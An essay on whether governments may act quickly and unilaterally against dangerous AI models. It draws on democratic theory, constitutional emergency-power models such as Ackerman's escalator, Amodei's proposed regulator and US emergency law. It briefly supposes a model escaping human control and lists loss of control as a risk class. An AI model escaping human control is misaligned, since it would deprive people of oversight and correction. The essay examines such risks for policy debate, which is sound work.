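Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to Hamilton's division in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount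 of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable danger.

Amodei had previously asked only for transparency. He feared that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would have aimed at the wrong risks, and said that Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary safety policy. Under a fixed list of requirements, companies could spend 95% of their compliance work on ones that matter little, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI posed real dangers to cybersecurity.

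Under his proposal, Congress would deliberate once about the four risks and the standards, and officials would then decide quickly about each model. This is probably the most defensible form of acting first, since elected representatives would have approved the power before anyone used it. But it doesn't help a government that faces a dangerous model before Congress has passed the law.

Amodei's position also gives him an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of wanting strict rules to lock in his company's dominance, and some did. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compared him to a drug company that designs an approval process too costly for makers of generic drugs. It quoted the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summarized Amodei's message as "please, dear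 legislators, ban my competition." The computing threshold would spare small developers, but it would cover the largest models that rivals give away free. This objection is a good reason to keep Anthropic from setting the threshold, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

### From "someone must act" to "this official may act"

Suppose that a new model would help terrorists make a deadly virus, and that only one cabinet secretary can stop its release today. Being able to prevent a disaster is different from having the right to command other people, even if it seems to justify the secretary in stopping the release.

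A passer-by may break a window to pull a child out of a burning house, but may not then order the neighbours out of their homes for a month or decide which houses to inspect next week. Continuing power over other people needs a stronger basis than the danger that first prompted it. An official with such power should at least have legal authority, be competent to judge the danger and answer to someone who can overrule the decision. It also matters whether a better-placed body could have acted in time.

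Mittiga notes that Hobbes never made clear who may judge whether a ruler is in fact protecting people, and that he suggested perhaps only God could hold the ruler to account. The Roman Republic is a more useful example, because Mittiga says its Senate regularly reviewed and renewed a dictator's powers. Constitutional theorists have developed several rival models of such emergency rule.

Mittiga cites Chile's government in 2019 as one that failed the test. Students protested peacefully against a rise in metro fares, and the government sent in militarised police. Larger protests followed, some violent, and the government declared martial law and imposed curfews. Mittiga judges these measures illegitimate because the government was the main source of the danger and still had peaceful ways to calm the situation.

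Governments can also make AI dangerous. Amodei warns that a state with a fully automated drone army could entrench its power, since machines might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. An official who decides which models are too dangerous to release may work for a government that wants to use them, as the Pentagon's 30-day deployment directive shows.

Two days after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Amodei had asked for a law with outside testing and protection against political favouritism, but Congress had not passed one. Even if the department was right that someone had to act, the need to act did not by itself give it the authority that such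 a law would have given.

Strict conditions are risky because there may be nobody who meets them all in a real emergency. Under a more modest principle, an official with an imperfect claim to authority could take the smallest step that keeps the danger from becoming irreversible, and that step would last only until a body with a better claim could decide. This would justify delaying a release for some days, but not writing the permanent rules.

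### The right to an equal say

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracy is more than a useful way to reach good decisions. He starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. But people disagree about what those interests are, and each person tends to favour arrangements that suit their own background and beliefs. A group that imposes its view, however sincerely, treats everyone else's judgement as inferior. A society can treat its members as equals in a way they can all see only by giving each of them an equal say. On this view, an agency that restricts AI without consulting anyone wrongs people even if the restriction is wise.

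Jeremy Waldron reached a similar conclusion in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He thinks politics begins when people need a common course of action but disagree about which one. Majority voting respects them because it counts each person's view equally and doesn't require anyone to pretend the disagreement has gone away.

Voters elect a president or a government, which gives an executive some authority to act, and more than a company has. But that authority is limited, because people vote on many issues at once and few could have known what an administration would later do about models that didn't yet exist. Both philosophers would also deny that an emergency cancels the right, although Christiano accepts that democratic authority has limits, such as when a majority strips some people of basic rights.

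But neither argument requires long delay. Waldron's starting point includes the need for a decision, and a majority can vote in an afternoon. Some of the procedures that slow legislatures down give opponents of a rule more than an equal say. In the US, for example, just over a third of one chamber can sustain a president's veto. Someone who cares about political equality has good reason to object to unilateral executive action, and some reason to object to that kind of delay.

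### Do larger groups judge better?

Hélène Landemore argues that democracy is justified by its results. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she claims that a large, varied group often makes better decisions than a small group of abler people, because abler people tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. Since nobody can know in advance whose perspective will matter on a new problem, she argues that it is safest to include everyone, or a random sample.

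She draws on work by the social scientist Scott Page, including an identity about group predictions:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the group's average

Suppose the true risk of an accident is 40% and three people guess 20%, 50% and 80%. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their average guess is 50%, and their squared distances from it are 900, 0 and 900, which average 600. The squared error of the group's average guess is therefore 700 − 600 = 100, so it is off by only 10 points, while two of the three people were off by 20 and 40 points.

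The identity always holds, but it doesn't show that adding people helps. Newcomers who know nothing about AI may increase the average error by more than they increase the variety. Landemore also relies on Page and Lu Hong's theorem that a random group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. The theorem applies only under certain conditions, including that every member is reasonably competent and that someone can always improve on a solution that isn't the best. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem doesn't support the broad claims people have drawn from it.

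If Landemore is right, a government should worry when five like-minded officials make a decision alone. It could reduce that problem in a few days by asking biologists, security specialists, hospital managers and users of the model to criticise the plan. Her argument supports consulting a variety of people more than it supports deliberating for longer, though members of the public need some time to learn the subject. Designers of citizens' assemblies have tried to find out how little time is enough.

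### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Experts can estimate how likely an AI system is to cause harm, but that estimate doesn't determine whether people should accept the risk. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that setting acceptable levels of harm to human life requires democratic deliberation, and that global governance efforts have not yet produced agreement on those levels for AI.

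Nuclear power is a field that did settle on thresholds. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Physicists could calculate whether a reactor met the goal, but physics could not determine whether the limit should be 0.1% or 1%. The commission had to choose, and it published a draft for public comment first.

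Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued more broadly in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not adequately address critical questions. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. If they are right, officials who consult only technical experts may overlook harms that matter to the people who suffer them.

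Others fear that a wider agenda will crowd out the worst dangers. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quoted Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called the confusion between existential risk and bias in AI-generated pictures "totally absurd". Solana has a point about urgency, because a government doesn't need to settle what counts as fair treatment in an image generator before it blocks a model that helps people make biological weapons.

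A stronger reply is that people hardly disagree about the largest risks. Almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of human extinction, so if experts could establish that figure, a vote on the threshold would add little. But there are no past cases from which to calculate it, and experts' estimates vary enormously. As the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, whether evidence is strong enough to act on depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An official who acts on weak evidence of a terrible danger is therefore making a value judgement about false alarms. A government could let the public discuss how to weigh false alarms before any particular model is at issue, and leave experts to apply the answer.

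### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question how much a fast block would achieve. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In the newer essay, all three call advanced AI transformative but expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, blocking one company's model protects people only until another developer releases a similar one.

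They want governments to put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. They value institutions as a source of stability but also want them seriously reformed. They criticise people who treat existing rules and professions as fixed, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that it becomes an obstacle when preserving the status quo turns into a goal in itself.

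Deliberation is useful for building resilience, since reforming hospitals, courts or regulators requires the cooperation of the people who work in them. Resilience works less well where attackers have a large advantage, and Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks for this reason. A software company can send out a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Resilience takes years to build, so a government that relies on it also needs to start early.

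Lisa Poggiali, an adviser at the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, defends slowness more directly in *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance* (2025). She writes that powerful actors use speed to get around accountability, and that "strategic slowness" lets democrats ensure consultation and inclusion. She cites the World Wide Web Consortium, in which companies, government and technologists worked out open standards for the web. But social media companies did not slow down while everyone else deliberated, and Poggiali says that policymakers failed to create a democratic model for governing social media and have been trying to catch up ever since.

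### A ban until the public agrees

One proposal tries to avoid this by making developers wait. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

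The statement requires public consent to lift the ban but doesn't specify how much consent a government needs to impose it. This combines both approaches, because a government would act first so that the public could deliberate before anything irreversible happened. It also shifts the burden of proof from critics, who now have to persuade a legislature to stop a developer, to developers, who would have to persuade the public to lift the ban.

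Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, raised the main objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, relays the debate in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that a ban would need global coordination, and that a global body able to enforce it would have essentially unchecked power. He also worried that a ban lasting until someone proves superintelligence safe would stop much of the research needed to prove it. Supporters gave several answers:

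- The writer Scott Alexander said that people can declare a shared aim first and work out specific plans later.
- Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.
- Another commentator, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without any centralised world power.

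Simeon's point is persuasive for drugs or aircraft. But a country that allows an unsafe aircraft mostly endangers its own passengers and the places the aircraft flies to, while one that allowed an uncontrollable superintelligence might endanger everyone, so banning it would probably require much stronger enforcement across borders.

"Strong public buy-in" is also vague, because the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed or who would measure support. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever met the two conditions. If none could, the ban would be permanent in practice, and its supporters would need to defend it as one. A legislature could remove much of the vagueness by naming a procedure for ending the ban, such as a vote or a referendum.

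### Is delay a decision too?

People who favour quick action often reply that a government can't avoid deciding, because while it deliberates, unelected developers choose what to build and release. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing there that the company had to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let OpenAI build it.

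Doing nothing isn't neutral, because a state without an AI law still protects developers' property, enforces their contracts and guards their data centres. If it could stop a dangerous release and doesn't, it shares responsibility for any harm that follows.

But some delays have democratic approval. If a legislature debates an AI bill and votes it down, an executive who then imposes the same rules overrides its decision. The legislature's choice is much less clear if it never brings the bill to a vote. The US Senate was in that position in September 2026, so developers could not fairly describe its inaction as permission.

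The reply shows that rule by developers lacks public consent, but unilateral executive action may lack it too. An elected president answers to voters and courts, which is a real advantage over a company's board, though a president can also use the police, which a company can't. Amodei, who runs one of the companies, doubts that people can safely entrust advanced AI fully to either companies or governments, and wants checks on both.

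A government that blocks a model also decides for the people who would have benefited from it, such as patients waiting for a drug it might have helped find. Officials may give these people too little weight because they are hard to identify and seldom know what they have lost.

Acting and delaying both impose something on people who haven't agreed to it, so the better choice is usually whichever leaves the public more able to decide later. The public can still allow a model that a government has held back for a few weeks, but it can't take back one that a developer has released for anyone to download. This favours a short block over an irreversible release, but it doesn't support a block that officials can renew forever without a vote.

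### People abroad who have no vote

Even a perfectly democratic national law gives no say to most of the people it affects, because they live in other countries. The Commerce Department's measure of June 2026 concerned users outside the United States, who had no vote for the president who appointed the department's head. They would also have had no say in a law passed by Congress after two years of hearings.

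Political theorists disagree about whether foreign users should have a say in the department's decision. Robert Goodin has defended the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. Foreign users who lose access to a model clearly qualify. A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a state subjects to its commands. The department commanded Anthropic, an American company, and foreign users only felt the effects, so their claim is weak under this principle.

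The argument from security doesn't justify restricting foreign users. Hobbes and Mittiga explain why a government may restrict the people it protects, but the US government doesn't protect foreign users in return for their obedience. People abroad may also want the United States to act, though. If an American model could help someone start a pandemic, Congress's inaction would endanger people in Kenya or Brazil who had no vote on it. In the *Trail Smelter* case (1941), an international tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. By analogy, the US may owe it to foreigners to stop a dangerous release at its source. That duty would support blocking a model for everyone more than cutting off only foreigners, who would still be exposed to whatever Americans did with it.

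A treaty would give other countries a say, but treaties are slow, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows. Amodei suggests starting with a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join. Governments could form such a coalition faster than a global treaty, and its members would have consented to its rules. But countries outside it would face growing pressure to accept standards they had no part in writing.

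## How do constitutional theories of emergency government apply to an AI crisis?

Constitutional theorists have long argued about who may use extraordinary power in a crisis and how a country can make sure they give it up afterward. Most had in mind invasions, revolts or terrorist attacks, which start visibly and eventually end. An AI crisis might be invisible at first, might never clearly end, and might give new tools to the officials managing it.

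### Temporary dictators

The oldest model is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic, which *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) calls the first great experiment with states of emergency. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so both had reason to resist appointing a dictator unless Rome really needed one. The dictator held vast military and police powers for up to six months, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war.

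Mittiga describes the Senate as renewing dictators' powers, but Ackerman says nobody could renew a dictator's term. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed their term. But the office later helped destroy the Republic, when Sulla and then Julius Caesar held it without the six-month limit.

The political scientist Clinton Rossiter tried to adapt the Roman idea to modern states in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He thought democracies needed such a system to survive serious crises, and he set eleven conditions for it. The most important for AI are these:

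- The government must need the emergency regime to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
- The people who will hold the power must not be the ones who decide when it begins or ends.
- Whoever starts the regime must also provide for its end.
- No measure may be permanent in character or effect.
- After the crisis, the country must return as fully as possible to its earlier political conditions.

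Ackerman doubts that a modern country would replace its leader in an emergency, as the Romans did. He writes that a country lucky enough to have a Winston Churchill in a crisis should not push him out for fear of his ambitions. But a president who stays in office and also declares the emergency breaks Rossiter's rule that whoever will hold emergency powers should not decide when to invoke them.

### Acting outside the law

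John Locke based legitimate government on consent but still allowed rulers to act without it in some cases. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes this power, which he called prerogative, as acting for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. He reasoned that a legislature isn't always sitting, is often too large and slow, and can't foresee everything. For example, during a fire it may be right to pull down an innocent man's house to stop the flames from spreading.

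Stopping one dangerous AI model resembles Locke's example of pulling down a house to keep a fire from spreading. But neighbours can see a fire and judge afterwards whether the ruler did right, while the public may not be able to see the danger from an AI model. If a ruler abuses the power to act outside the law, which Locke calls prerogative, and no court can stop him, the people have only an "appeal to Heaven", meaning resistance. Locke also thought the people could limit prerogative by law, so a legislature that sets rules for AI emergencies takes nothing that belonged to the ruler.

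The German jurist Carl Schmitt went much further in *Political Theology* (1922), writing, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no constitution can define an extreme emergency in advance or list what it will require, so a constitution can at most name who decides. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and Ackerman counts him among the fascist thinkers who used the idea of emergency against liberal democracy.

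Carl Schmitt was right that the law can't define every emergency in advance, and there is no agreed definition of an AI emergency. But a legislature can still limit emergency power. Even if it can't predict what a future model will do, it can decide who must approve a shutdown and when that approval expires.

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed that an official who thinks a catastrophe requires illegal action may take it, but must admit it openly. The public then decides whether to ratify the action, for example through a law that protects the official from liability, or let the courts punish them. This process is meant to keep the illegal action from corrupting the law. Because officials can't be sure of ratification, they should break the law only when they are convinced they must.

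Gross wanted to keep courts from stretching the law to approve what a frightened government had done. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle behind the ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later governments to use. Ackerman replied to Gross that lawlessness may escalate once officials treat it as a virtue, because they can stir up more panic to stay in power.

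Ratification would also be difficult if an official illegally stopped a training run, because voters would have little evidence that this had prevented a disaster. Gross's model suits a single act better than a long programme. A months-long halt to training would require companies to keep obeying an order that the government admits is illegal, and some would challenge it in court immediately.

### Ackerman's escalator

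Ackerman wanted a legal alternative to all of this. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and expected more on that scale. He thought they would cause panic without destroying the state, and that politicians would use the panic to take away liberties for good. He therefore argued that a state of emergency should reassure the public for a short time and then end.

Ackerman's main device is a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive can act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, or for at most two weeks if it isn't. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months need 60% of the legislature, the two after that need 70%, and every later extension needs 80%. A small minority can eventually end the emergency by voting against an extension, so a president who expects to need its votes has reason to use the powers carefully.

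Ackerman saw that requiring a larger legislative majority for each extension of emergency powers would tempt the executive to hide its mistakes. He therefore proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before every vote. South Africa already has a simpler version of these rising vote thresholds. Parliament approves an emergency and its first extension by a simple majority, and each further extension, for up to three months, needs 60% of the National Assembly.

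The most detailed reply came from two other law professors, Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They doubted that reassurance should be the main goal, since people may have good reason to be afraid and their fear puts pressure on the government to fix the problem. They thought that after a few false alarms the public would treat each new declaration as an empty political exercise. And once the label "emergency" exists, politicians who refuse to use it after a small attack will look weak.

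Their most important objection for AI is that Ackerman's plan gives the government the wrong kind of power. Much of the work that prevents attacks is dull and continuous, such as translating and comparing intelligence reports. The plan gives the executive sweeping powers for a few months, which makes it "broad where it needs to be narrow" and too short for that work. Ackerman replied in *This Is Not a War* that the worst danger is a second strike soon after the first, while officials are still trying to catch up with the terrorists.

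For AI, Tribe and Gudridge have the stronger argument. A regulator that tests every large model before release needs a narrow, permanent power. Sweeping powers that begin after an attack would help catch the attackers, but the model they used would already have been released.

### Deference and ordinary statutes

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think critics worry too much about emergency power. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade some liberty for security, and that they make this tradeoff no worse in emergencies than at other times. They think judges handle it worse than usual in emergencies, because judges know less than the executive and act more slowly. They conclude that courts and legislatures should mostly defer to the executive. In later work, they relied on elections and public opinion, more than on law, to restrain presidents.

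The argument for deferring to the executive in an emergency depends on the executive knowing more than anyone else. In a terrorist crisis it usually does, because it runs the intelligence services. In an AI crisis, developers know the most about their own models, and much of the government's information is what they choose to share. Judges would know even less than the executive, so they would still have some reason to defer to it. Congress would have much less reason to defer, because its committees can summon the same developers.

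*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, examines where emergency powers come from. Many constitutions have a clause that suspends some normal rules during an emergency. But stable democracies seldom use these clauses, and instead pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers for a time. Courts can review how officials use these powers, and the constitution stays fully in force. The risk is that a statute passed in a crisis becomes a permanent part of normal law.

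The Niskanen Center, a think tank, cites the observation that unstable democracies use emergency powers far more often than stable ones, frequently to protect the government from its political opponents. This pattern may reflect the instability of those democracies more than the effect of emergency clauses, because a government that wants to crush its opponents will look for any tool.

Johnson (2020), in *Executives in Crisis*, blames emergency clauses more directly, concluding that they invite leaders to extend their hold on power. The article compares Weimar Germany, Charles de Gaulle's France and Indira Gandhi's India with the United States, which has no general emergency clause. But Johnson chose the three foreign cases because emergency powers had led to dictatorial rule there, so they can't show how often emergency powers lead to it. Posner and Vermeule think other factors, such as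 a country's stage of development, probably matter more.

An AI law passed in advance would follow the statutory model, and a legislature could limit it to particular AI systems and dangers. A constitutional emergency clause couldn't be as specific, because it also has to cover wars, floods and epidemics.

### A danger nobody can see yet

Most of these theories rely on people being able to see when an emergency has begun. Ackerman insists on this, and would allow a state of emergency only after a major attack, which politicians can't invent. He rejects the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services report serious threats every day, usually in secret, so a president could always find one to cite.

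Under this rule, a government could not declare an emergency on the basis of an expert forecast that a model would escape human control next year. It would have to wait until the model had escaped, when emergency powers might be useless. Ackerman accepts that his plan isn't meant for threats to the survival of the state, and concedes that giving the executive unlimited power "may well be a plausible response" to those. His plan therefore covers an AI-enabled cyberattack, but not the catastrophes that worry AI researchers most.

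A forecast crisis also fails the common legal test that an emergency must be sudden. The law professor Babette Boliek, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *What Makes an Emergency?*, says that emergency power "is not the same as power to address a serious problem". *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that an event foreseeable long in advance can't be an emergency, because Congress has time to deal with it.

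That is a good objection to calling AI in general an emergency, after years of public warnings, but a weaker one to calling a particular discovery an emergency. Scientists had warned of pandemics for decades, but few people denied that COVID-19 was an emergency when it came. If a routine test showed that a model already in wide use could design a deadly virus, the discovery would be just as sudden.

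China is trying to act before an AI emergency begins. Its emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the authorities are extending this system to advanced AI but are still working out how prevention and warning would operate. The paper suggests borrowing from AI companies' own safety policies, under which developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release and, if they find any, apply stricter safeguards planned in advance.

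A test result is a better trigger for emergency powers than a secret intelligence report, because outside experts can repeat the test. But any trigger that takes effect before harm occurs will produce more false alarms than one that takes effect only after an attack, and companies will dispute results that cost them money.

### An emergency without an end

Wars between states usually end with a surrender or a treaty. Ackerman objected to the phrase "war on terrorism" partly because nobody could say when such a war was over. Even an ordinary state of emergency can outlast its cause. In 1961 de Gaulle used Article 16 of the French constitution against an attempted military coup in Algeria, then kept the powers for months after the coup failed. Israel has been under a state of emergency since its creation in 1948, and a simple majority of its parliament, the Knesset, can renew it every year.

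Some AI crises would have a clear end. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the emergency is over once most users have installed the fix. But if the danger is that developers know how to build uncontrollable AI, the emergency lasts as long as that knowledge does. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that American constitutional practice assumes emergencies are rare and temporary, and that AI breaks this assumption because it gives attackers a lasting advantage. In his example, a foreign power uses AI to attack the electricity grid and the banks. The crisis passes within 48 hours, but the government never dismantles the surveillance systems it set up in response.

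Rozenshtein may overstate the attackers' advantage, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. But his example holds even if the advantage doesn't last, as long as officials keep a tool they find useful.

Rossiter's return to earlier conditions may also be impossible. Once powerful AI exists, ending emergency measures may not restore the economy or politics that existed before. In Lawfare, Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend some emergency measures that deliberately move policy in a new direction, but only in severe crises that come from outside the political system. An AI crisis hardly comes from outside in a country whose government buys and promotes AI. A government that expects a danger to last for decades needs a permanent law, and emergency powers can at best cover the months until the legislature passes one.

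### An executive that AI makes stronger

Rome separated the people who declared an emergency from the person who used emergency powers, and Rossiter argued for the same separation. It gives the people who declare the emergency no personal reason to exaggerate the danger. The separation matters more with AI, because the technology itself can make an executive more powerful.

Presidents have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people could be slow, merciful or unwilling. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks AI will remove much of this limit on their power. He cites Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis system that lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. A president could use similar systems to detect nearly every breach of immigration or tax law, or to send each voter a different defence of the same policy. AI could also apply the president's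 preferences to decisions that officials throughout the government now make for themselves.

An emergency halt to AI development could strengthen the executive if it stopped companies but exempted the military and the intelligence services. The executive would then have the most advanced AI in the country, and a reason to prolong the halt. Rozenshtein adds that a president's own AI systems may soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. Public opinion, which Posner and Vermeule trust to constrain the president, also seems less reliable if the president can flood the public with persuasive messages.

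Much of this is prediction, and a legislature could limit it by also applying the halt to government laboratories. Ackerman's opposition-led committees would help too, provided their members had staff who could understand the test results.

These theorists mostly feared leaders who declare too many emergencies, but President Trump dismissed the warnings that alarmed many members of Congress in September 2026. A president who expects AI to bring growth or military strength has reason to deny an emergency even when there is good evidence of one. Ackerman's plan doesn't solve this problem, because only the executive can start the emergency process. Rome's system was slightly better, since the Senate could propose a dictator. In Israel, the Knesset can declare an emergency without the government's consent.

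### A six-month halt, vote by vote

Suppose the United States had adopted Ackerman's escalator without his requirement of an actual attack. On 1 February 2027, with Congress in session, the president orders a six-month halt to all training runs above a set amount of computing power. The table is based on the assumptions that both chambers must approve, the first approval lasts two months, and each threshold applies to all 435 representatives and 100 senators.

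| Date in 2027 | Support needed to continue | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The president's order alone | None | None |
| 8 February | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| 8 April | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 8 June | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| 8 August, if the president wants a longer halt | 80% | 348 | 80 |

The halt can last until 1 August only if three votes succeed. The June vote is the hardest to win, and it covers only the last 54 days. No party has held 70% of the seats in either chamber in more than eighty years, so the halt would need strong support from both parties.

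Past crisis laws suggest how hard these tests would be to pass. The PATRIOT Act would have passed even the 80% test. The 2008 bank rescue won 263 votes in the House and 74 in the Senate, so it would have passed the 60% test in April by two votes in the House and failed the higher test in June. Congress passed the first law after terrorists had killed thousands of people and the second while banks were failing. An AI halt based on a forecast would probably start with less support.

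Ackerman expected support for emergency powers to fall as fear faded, and he wanted it to, because the danger would usually have faded by then too. But the danger from AI may grow during a halt. According to Rozenshtein, the computing power used in training has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that pace, if companies kept building data centres during a six-month halt, the first training runs after it could be about twice as large as the last ones before it. The escalator would then make the halt harder to extend as ending it became riskier.

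It would also help the companies, because by June the votes of 31 senators would be enough to end the halt. Lobbyists would need to persuade far fewer people than to defeat an ordinary bill. Restarting the halt would be difficult, because Ackerman lowers the threshold only gradually after an emergency lapses. On his schedule, a new halt would need 70% support until August and 60% until October.

Ackerman had good reason to make the steps so steep, because the government would be holding hundreds or thousands of people without normal evidence, and each extra month would do them more harm. A training halt costs companies money and delays useful products, which is serious but much less harmful than imprisonment. A legislature could therefore justify a gentler escalator for AI, or longer periods between votes.

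The repeated votes would still be valuable because every two months the government would have to explain what it had learned about the models and what would make it safe to resume training. Opposition members with access to the documents could tell the public if the government had learned nothing.

Ackerman accepted that he couldn't get his plan into the US Constitution and suggested an ordinary statute instead. But a president and a simple majority of Congress can amend a statute, so they could remove the escalator if they wanted to keep the halt. Tribe and Gudridge also note that a statute setting supermajority voting rules for Congress raises constitutional questions.

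### What a US president can declare

The United States has no escalator requiring larger legislative majorities each time an emergency is extended. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare a national emergency without anyone else's approval. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration makes available, including powers to freeze assets and to shut down or take over communications facilities. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto the measure. In 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both chambers passed a resolution to end the emergency, but he vetoed it and the emergency continued.

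The president therefore declares the emergency, uses the powers and largely decides when they end, contrary to both of Rossiter's rules on who makes these decisions. Declarations lapse after a year, but the president alone can renew them. In June 2023 Canaparo and Larkin counted 41 active emergencies, the oldest of which had lasted 43 years. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) warns that partisanship and deadlock in Congress tempt presidents to invent crises. The libertarian Cato Institute has proposed that declarations expire after about 20 days unless Congress approves them.

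Courts provide a stronger check. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" between the two. Jackson suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and thought them compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them.

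A president who ordered a halt to AI training without a statute would probably be in that zone, since by late 2026 Congress had debated AI safety bills but had neither passed nor voted down a general one. A president could cite the 137 provisions, but Congress wrote most of them long before anyone trained a large AI model. The most widely used of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), deals with foreign threats and property. It might let a president block foreign investment in an AI developer, but it gives little support for stopping an American company from training a model in Texas.

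The Supreme Court made it harder to stretch that law in February 2026. Trump had declared that trade deficits were an emergency and used IEEPA to put tariffs on nearly every country, though the Act doesn't mention tariffs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the court held six to three that the Act did not authorise the tariffs. Four months earlier, Rozenshtein had said that courts defer "almost automatically" when a president combines national security with an emergency, and the ruling is strong evidence against this. However, the court decided only which powers the Act grants, not whether trade deficits were really an emergency.

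The ruling also came more than ten months after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs. A six-month halt could have started and finished in that time, though a lower court might have blocked it sooner. The Supreme Court ruled faster in *Youngstown*, within two months of the seizure.

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. He planned to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats would control both chambers, and to make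 human survival central to his case (Curi 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*).

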